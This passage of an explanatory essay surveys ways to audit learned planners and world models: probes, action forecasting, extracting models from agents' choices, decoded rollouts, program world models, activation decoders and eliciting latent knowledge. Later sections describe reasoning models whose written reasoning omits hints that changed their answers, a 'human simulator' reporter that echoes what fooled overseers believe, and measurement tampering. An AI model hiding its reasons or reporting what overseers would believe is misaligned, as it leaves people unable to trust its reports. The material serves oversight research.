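$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. A simpler solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then build up as it predicts one position after another, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better. Adding noise to the positions during training makes the network more tolerant of its own errors, and with that change, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data tested.

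The repaired network predicted orbits well, but it still behaved like Kepler. It fitted an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continued the curve. Liu and colleagues report that it developed representations of force only when they restricted it to the most recent positions. The reason is visible in the standard approximation for motion over a short time step $\Delta t$:

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t)\approx 2\vec r(t)-\vec r(t-\Delta t)+(\Delta t)^2\,\vec a(\vec r(t)).$$

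The first two terms continue the last step in a straight line, and the third bends the path towards the sun. In the units Liu and colleagues use, with a time step of 0.2, the bend is 0.04 at distance 1 from the sun and 0.01 at distance 2. A network given only two positions has to learn how the bend depends on distance, which is Newton's law. One given many positions can avoid learning this, since three points are enough to determine an ellipse with the sun at one focus.

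This reply shows that a general-purpose network can learn something like the law, and it weakens any claim that such networks can only collect special-purpose rules. But part of the discovery came from the researchers. They shortened the history given to the network because they knew that Newtonian mechanics depends only on the recent past, and they could recognise the right representation because they already had Newton's law. In terms of the information limit, locality belongs to the built-in assumptions $A$, and the data alone had not been enough for the network to learn a Newtonian rather than a Keplerian model. Liu and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue, fairly, that assumptions such as smoothness and locality are very general. A scientist in an unfamiliar field might well try them, but she would still need a way to tell which of two accurate networks had found the mechanism.

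One way would be to intervene in the system. Suppose both networks have learned only from undisturbed orbits, and a spacecraft fires its engine halfway round. The network that fits a single ellipse to all the earlier positions now predicts wrongly, because those positions come from two different orbits. The network that uses only the last two positions predicts correctly again once both come from after the burn. A planner's actions disturb a system in the same way, and the matched-intervention audit tests a model's predictions of their effects.

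## Methods for auditing models that are not written in text

The researchers who looked for Newton's law inside a network already knew the law. An auditor checking a planner's conclusion before anyone acts on it usually has no known answer to compare it with. If the planner reasoned in latent states, the auditor has no written steps to check either.

Suppose the planner in the building with rooms A to D wrongly writes, "The door from B to D is open, so D is two moves away." The auditor can check the claim by trying the door. If the planner only passes a latent state from one prediction to the next, the same mistake is still present, but the auditor doesn't know which numbers encode it, which step introduced it, or whether the model represents doors at all.

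Written reasoning is an imperfect record too, because it can omit something that determined the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to questions for language models that reason in writing. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1.

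A written explanation can still be useful even if it doesn't show how the model reached its conclusion, because the conclusion holds if the premises are true and the steps are valid. MuZero's search tree, by contrast, is an exact record of what produced the move, since the visit counts come only from those rollouts, but the states in the tree are unreadable.

Language models can also reason without writing their reasoning out as text. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) fed a model's last internal vector back in as its next input, in place of a word. This worked better than written reasoning on a logic task that required search, but worse on school mathematics.

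### Forecasting what the agent will do

An auditor who can't read a plan may still be able to use it. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a separate network, the predictor, to forecast an agent's next five moves in Sokoban. They compared four agents and gave the predictor a different kind of internal information for each:

| Agent | How it plans | What the predictor received |
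|---|---|---|
| MuZero | tree search in a learned model | the most visited rollout |
| Thinker | learns for itself how to use a learned model | all rollouts and a summary of the search tree |
| DRC | implicitly | the network's memory at every tick |
| IMPALA | does not plan | the last convolutional layer |

A forecast counted as correct only if all five moves were right. Given only the board and the current move, the predictor forecast MuZero's moves correctly 40% of the time. When it also saw the most visited rollout, it was correct 87% of the time. If mistakes were independent and equally likely at every move, the predictor would get each move right 83% of the time without the rollout and 97% with it, and would get 20 moves in a row right 3% and 57% of the time. The real figure for long plans is probably lower, because MuZero searches again before every move and can abandon its earlier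 plan.

Thinker's rollouts helped about as much as MuZero's. The internal states of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately. IMPALA doesn't plan, so the improvement from its states presumably comes from something else, such as a representation of the board that is easier to learn from than the raw picture. The same could be true of DRC, and we can't tell from this experiment whether it is. The evidence that DRC plans comes from the probes and interventions of Bush and colleagues.

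Chung and colleagues also had the predictor forecast whether the agent would, within five steps, stand on a random empty square they had painted blue. The plans of MuZero and Thinker improved the forecasts a great deal. The internal states of DRC and IMPALA didn't improve them at all, probably because the blue paint has no effect on reward and the networks had learned to ignore it.

This result is partly due to the design. Chung and colleagues had replaced MuZero's usual model with one that also learns to predict the whole screen, so its latent states contained the blue square. A rollout from the original, value-equivalent MuZero would still list the planned moves, but its latent states might not contain the square.

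An auditor can also run the agent inside a separately learned world model and watch what it does there, without examining its internals. This worked extremely well for DRC and IMPALA, giving better forecasts than the explicit planners' own plans did. However, the learned model was nearly perfect, which is hard to achieve outside Sokoban. Chung and colleagues therefore made the modelling harder by shrinking the network, replacing a quarter of the agent's moves at random with standing still, or displaying the agent slightly away from its true position.

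When the learned model was bad, forecasts of an agent's moves generally lost less accuracy if they relied on the planner's own rollouts than if they relied on simulating the agent. An agent simulated in a bad model may behave oddly because it meets situations it never saw in training, but a plan it makes with a bad model is still the plan it is about to follow. Results for forecasting events were mixed, since a plan doesn't show where the agent will end up if the model is wrong about what the moves do.

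A rollout can accurately predict what an agent will do even when it is wrong about the world. In the building example, an auditor can correctly predict from the false plan that the agent will go to B and try the door to D. This is useful to know in advance if trying the door is dangerous, but the auditor can't learn from the plan that the door is locked.

The trial covers one game, five moves and agents that always take their top-ranked action. The predictor also has to learn from recordings of the finished agent, up to 50,000 moves in this case, so the agent has to act before anyone can forecast its actions.

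### Recovering the model from the agent's choices

*General agents need world models* proves that sufficiently general agents must have learned a predictive model, and the proof includes a method for extracting that model. The auditor gives the agent goals and observes its first move, without needing access to the network. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) give the details in the preprint *General agents contain world models*.

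The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which the agent can see the full state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent must be competent in a specific sense: for every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. Let $P$ be the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Then the agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat P$ with

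$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The more competent the agent and the deeper its goals, the smaller the error.

To see where the estimate comes from, take a robot whose machine jams 35% of the time when the robot presses start. The auditor wants to recover that figure and offers a choice between two ways to succeed. The robot can turn left first and then press start 20 times with at most $k$ jams, or turn right first and press start 20 times with more than $k$ jams. It can't influence the jams, so a competent robot has to turn towards whichever outcome is likelier. The binomial distribution gives the chances:

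| $k$ | At most $k$ jams (left) | More than $k$ jams (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.5% | 75.5% |
| 6 | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| 7 | 60.1% | 39.9% |
| 8 | 76.2% | 23.8% |

An optimal robot turns right up to $k=6$ and left from $k=7$. The algorithm takes the first $k$ at which the robot turns left, subtracts a half and divides by the number of trials, which gives $6.5/20=0.325$. The goal has depth 41, so the theorem bounds the error at 0.107, and the actual error is 0.025.

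A robot with $\delta=0.5$ may fall to half of the best achievable success rate, but it still can't hide much if it chooses deterministically. At $k=5$ it must turn right, because 24.5% is less than half of 75.5%, and at $k=8$ it must turn left. It therefore switches at $k=6$, 7 or 8, so the estimate lies between 0.275 and 0.375.

Randomness makes the choices less informative. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, but only for $\delta$ below one half. At one half, an agent could answer every question by tossing a coin and still count as competent, so an auditor would learn nothing from its choices.

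Cifuentes also shows that much simpler questions are enough. The robot chooses between betting on a jam on the next press and betting on $m$ presses in a row without a jam. If it acts on a 35% chance of a jam, it will prefer the bet on two clean presses, which has a $0.65^2=42\%$ chance of winning, but not the bet on three, which has a 27% chance. If $p$ is the jam probability the robot acts on, these two choices imply that $(1-p)^3<p<(1-p)^2$, which puts $p$ between 0.318 and 0.382. Longer runs narrow the range further.

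### What the extraction recovers

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities:

| Depth setting | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
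| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Questions deeper than 100 hardly help, probably because the remaining error is already about the size of the agent's own error. With 100 combinations of state and action, 10,000 steps give roughly 100 observations of each, and a frequency estimated from 100 observations of a 20% event is typically off by about 0.03. This suits an audit, which is meant to recover what the agent has learned, including its mistakes.

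All of these agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the recovery still worked. They were all explicit planners that answered every question by consulting a learned table of transition probabilities, so there was certainly a model to find, although the algorithm had access only to their choices. The trial therefore supports the extraction procedure, while the claim that an agent built without a world model contains one depends on the theorem.

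A huge table listing the right first move for every goal would also satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and the algorithm would extract the same probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the agent plans with its model. So the method doesn't show whether rollouts added to what the agent had learned.

The error bound is also circular. Calculating $\delta$ requires knowing the best achievable chance of success, which in turn requires the true probabilities that the audit was meant to supply. An auditor can run the extraction without knowing $\delta$, but must then check some of the recovered probabilities against the environment before trusting the rest.

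This method can miss rare events. If $P$ is one in a thousand, even a perfect agent with goals of depth 1,001 leaves an error bound of 0.0014, which is larger than $P$. The estimate could therefore be zero, leading the auditor to conclude that an accident can't happen. Richens and colleagues also prove that no procedure can bound the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals, because such an agent just has to identify the best next action.

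Cifuentes drops the assumption that the agent sees everything and proves that his version of the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. He calls this "weirdness" and explains that the goals still refer to the hidden states, so a competent agent must know the odds even though it may reach a goal without noticing. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying world. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav instead let the auditor reset the environment and question the agent repeatedly from similar histories, and they recover a model of what the agent will observe.

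In practice, most existing planners can't be audited by asking them to choose between sequences of states. MuZero, for example, pursues a single goal, so an auditor can't ask it to choose one sequence of Go positions over another. The auditor must also be able to name the states in the questions, which is difficult when the states are latent.

### Asking what a plan would lead to

If an agent can report outcomes, an auditor can question it more directly. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Asking the Right Questions*, give the agent a starting situation and a sequence of actions. The agent returns how many of the actions it could carry out and the situation it would end in. Their program uses the answers to build a list of rules in the user's vocabulary, each containing what must be true before an action and what changes afterwards.

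Guessing the rules is impractical because two actions and five yes-or-no facts allow $7^{10}$ possible rule sets, about 280 million. An action can require a fact to be true, require it to be false or not depend on it, and can then make the fact true, make it false or leave it unchanged. Of these nine combinations, Verma and colleagues exclude the two in which an action sets a fact to the value it already required, which leaves seven for each pairing of fact and action. Their program starts with partial rule sets and picks questions to which two of them give different answers. When it rejects a partial set, it also rules out every complete set that contains it.

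In the building, the program might recover the rule "to go from B to D, be in B". The auditor would notice that the rule has no condition about a lock, and could test it at the door. This works only if the auditor's vocabulary includes locks. Verma and colleagues assume that the user's concepts can express the agent's model, but there is no reason to expect this of a learned latent state.

What the recovered rules describe also depends on where the answers come from. In the basic set-up, the agent executes the actions in an outside simulator, so the rules describe what happens in that simulator. Verma and colleagues suggest that an agent with its own lookahead model could answer from that model instead, and the rules would then describe what the agent expects. An audit of a learned planner needs these expectations, and comparing the two sets of rules would show where the planner is wrong.

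### Pictures of a predicted future

Decoding latent states into images may be a quick way to audit a planner that works from camera images. Auditors record many pairs of images and latent states, train a decoder to reconstruct each image from its latent state, and then apply the decoder to the latent states in a rollout. This produces a short video of the future that the model predicts.

Chung and colleagues inspected such films from their Sokoban models. The ordinary model's pictures were accurate but slightly blurred. The smaller model showed a box going through a wall, and the blue square disappeared. When the agent randomly stood still, it gradually faded from the picture. When its displayed position was unreliable, it vanished completely.

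The box in the wall is clearly an error, but the fading is harder to interpret. Suppose the agent tries to move up five times and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.75. It ends five squares up 24% of the time, four squares up 40% of the time and three squares up 26% of the time. A model trained to minimise squared error draws the average of these outcomes, which is a faint agent on several squares. The picture is correct if read as a set of probabilities, but a viewer could easily conclude that the model had lost track of the agent. A model that draws one sharp outcome produces a better-looking picture but hides the uncertainty.

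A decoder can also draw things that the world model doesn't represent. In the corridor whose lamp has no effect on reward, a value-equivalent model may keep only the agent's position. If the lamp was on in 70% of the recorded images of the middle square, a decoder trained to draw sharp pictures will probably draw it lit whenever the agent is there. The film then shows a complete corridor, but the lamp comes from the decoder's training, and the model predicts nothing about it.

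An auditor can test whether a latent state has kept a fact, such as whether a lamp is on, by changing the fact and checking whether the decoded image changes. If the image shows the lamp lit either way, the latent state has lost that fact. Anand and colleagues trained a decoder that revealed such a loss in the game Chaser, where the character's position was missing five steps into an ordinary MuZero rollout.

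Even a realistic decoded image is limited evidence about the dynamics. Wang and colleagues warn that visual realism can conceal physical and causal errors. LeWM's plausible but inaccurate pendulum swings are an example. To check a decoded video, someone has to execute the same actions and compare the resulting frames with the predicted ones. The decoder helps mainly by showing which frame to look at.

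It is easier to make a model's predictions drawable as images while training it than afterwards. Chung and colleagues trained their model to reproduce the screen and saw no loss in the agent's performance. On Procgen, a similar addition to MuZero's training raised its score. Experiments by Grimm and colleagues suggest that in environments with much more irrelevant detail, a small model would have to divert some of its capacity to reproducing the screen.

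### World models written as programs

A model needs no translation if it is readable from the start. In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the world model as Python code. Their system, OneLife, receives no rewards or goals, only a single episode of undirected exploration in a version of Crafter, a survival game in which players craft items and fight hostile creatures.

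The code consists of small laws. Each has a precondition that determines when it applies and an effect on a few variables, such as a zombie's position. The language model proposes laws, and a second procedure adjusts their weights to fit the recorded episode. If law $i$ gives outcome $o$ the probability $\phi_i(o)$ and has weight $\theta_i$, the combined prediction is

$$p(o)\propto\prod_i \phi_i(o)^{\theta_i},$$

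where the product runs over the laws that apply. Suppose one law gives an 80% chance that a zombie steps towards the player and 20% that it steps away, and another gives 50% to each. With weights of 1, the products are 0.40 and 0.10, so the prediction stays at 80%. If the weight of the first law rises to 2, they become 0.32 and 0.02, and the prediction rises to 94%. Only the laws that made a prediction about the zombie have their weights adjusted when it moves, so an error leads back to particular lines of code.

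Khan and colleagues tested whether the finished model ranks the true next state above impossible ones. Their method, OneLife, did better than PoE-World, an earlier program-writing method, on 16 of 23 scenarios, each built around a different game mechanic. They also ran competing strategies inside the learned program and identified the better ones from the rollouts.

Readable code restores most of the checkability that Beisbart's pendulum program had and MuZero lacks. Every premise is a line that a person can dispute, and an auditor can test a single law, such as "zombies move towards the player", without running a whole plan. Anyone can also rerun a rollout and see which laws produced its conclusion. But a readable law can still be false, and readability doesn't reduce the number of laws that someone has to test.

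OneLife requires the state as structured text that lists every object and its properties, with nothing hidden. Crafter doesn't provide such a list, so Khan and colleagues rebuilt the game to produce one. Earlier methods of this kind mostly worked in grid worlds and Atari games for the same reason. A robot with a camera would first need a perception system to produce the list, and if that system misses an obstacle, the model will apply its laws to a state that leaves the obstacle out.

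A program learned alongside a neural planner also doesn't audit that planner, because it is a separate model of the environment. If the two disagree about a plan, the auditor has found something worth testing, but their agreement doesn't reveal what the planner's latent states contain. The audit is exact only if the planner runs its rollouts in the program.

### Translating activations into words

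For networks that already exist, the most ambitious approach is to train a second network to answer questions about the first one's activations. In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt do this with language models. They give a model an instruction, such as to adopt a certain persona, followed by an ordinary message. They then give the model's activations to a second language model, the decoder, and ask it a question, such as how the first model will behave. Because they wrote the instruction, they know the right answer and can train the decoder on many such cases.

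Activations contain much of the text the model has just read, so the decoder, like a powerful probe, may recover that text and work out the answer itself. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that addresses this worry. They trained a similar decoder on a wider range of tasks and applied it to models that had gained new facts or tendencies through further training. The relevant information was in the models' weights and not in the prompt, and the decoder could often recover it, although it had never seen activations from a model altered in this way. Across four auditing tasks, it did at least as well as earlier methods that use a model's internals, and was the best method on three.

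Both studies examine networks trained on human text, so the decoder and the network it decodes share much of their vocabulary. A planner's latent state was never connected to words, so someone would have to supply labelled examples, and people can label only the situations they understand.

### The reporter and the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* starts from that limit. In its example of a diamond in a vault, the reporter must determine from the predictor's internal states whether the diamond is still there. To train the reporter, people watch camera footage of many cases, write down the right answer for each, and reward the reporter for matching it.

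At least two reporters would do well. The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that into words. The human simulator works out what the camera footage will look like and answers with what a person watching it would believe. The two agree as long as people judge correctly. If a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

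Training can even favour the wrong one. Suppose people labelled 10,000 cases, and a thief fooled them in 20. The direct translator would disagree with those 20 labels while the human simulator would match all 10,000, so training that rewards agreement with the labels would favour the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues consider many possible remedies and look for a case in which each would fail. One remedy is to penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that translating is simpler than imitating a person. But a very capable predictor may represent the world in terms quite unlike ours, which could make translation enormously complicated without making the person any harder to imitate. Another remedy is to give the people who label the data better tools, perhaps with AI assistance. This exposes more kinds of tampering, but the reporter can learn to imitate the better-equipped people,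 including their mistakes about any tampering they still miss. Christiano and colleagues could not show that any training method would always produce the direct translator.

If a value-equivalent planner's latent state leaves out the lamp, the only accurate report is that the model has no information about it. A reporter trained on yes-or-no labels will still answer yes or no, presumably based on what people usually say about lamps in such corridors.

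Later experiments show that the worst case is not the usual one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They then trained linear probes in contexts where the model answered truthfully and applied them to prompts containing Bob's name. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if the model's answers had an AUROC of 1 (perfect separation of true from false statements) in truthful contexts and 0.5 (chance) in Bob's, the probe would score about 0.95 in Bob's. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, the method recovered 75% of the gap.

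The knowledge in these models was human knowledge, though, and the experimenters had added the errors on top of it. The experiment gives some reason to think that probes can generalise from easy questions to harder ones, but it didn't test them on facts that no person could have labelled.

A different line of work tries to do without labels, so that there is no human judgement to imitate. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, look for a quantity in the activations that behaves like truth. If $p^+$ is the probe's output for a statement and $p^-$ its output for the negation, they minimise

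$$\left(p^+-(1-p^-)\right)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from answering 50% to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, point out that many properties other than truth also fit. For any yes-or-no property of a question, both terms are zero if $p^+$ is 1 and $p^-$ is 0 when the answer is yes, and the reverse when it is no. "Alice thinks this statement is true" therefore fits as well as "this statement is true". When they added a fictional character's opinion to the prompts, the method often found that opinion instead of the truth, which is a small-scale example of the human simulator's failure.

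*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, studies the setting closest to the vault. They built text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether something happened, but tampering causes some positive readings. A detector can learn from cases known to be free of tampering, and then has to tell real successes from faked ones. Their methods outperformed simple baselines on most of the datasets but were well short of perfect.

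Simulated environments allow the same kind of test on planners. The simulator stores the true state, including facts the camera doesn't show. Experimenters can train a reporter using only labels from people who watch the footage, then use the stored state to score it on cases where the footage misleads those people.
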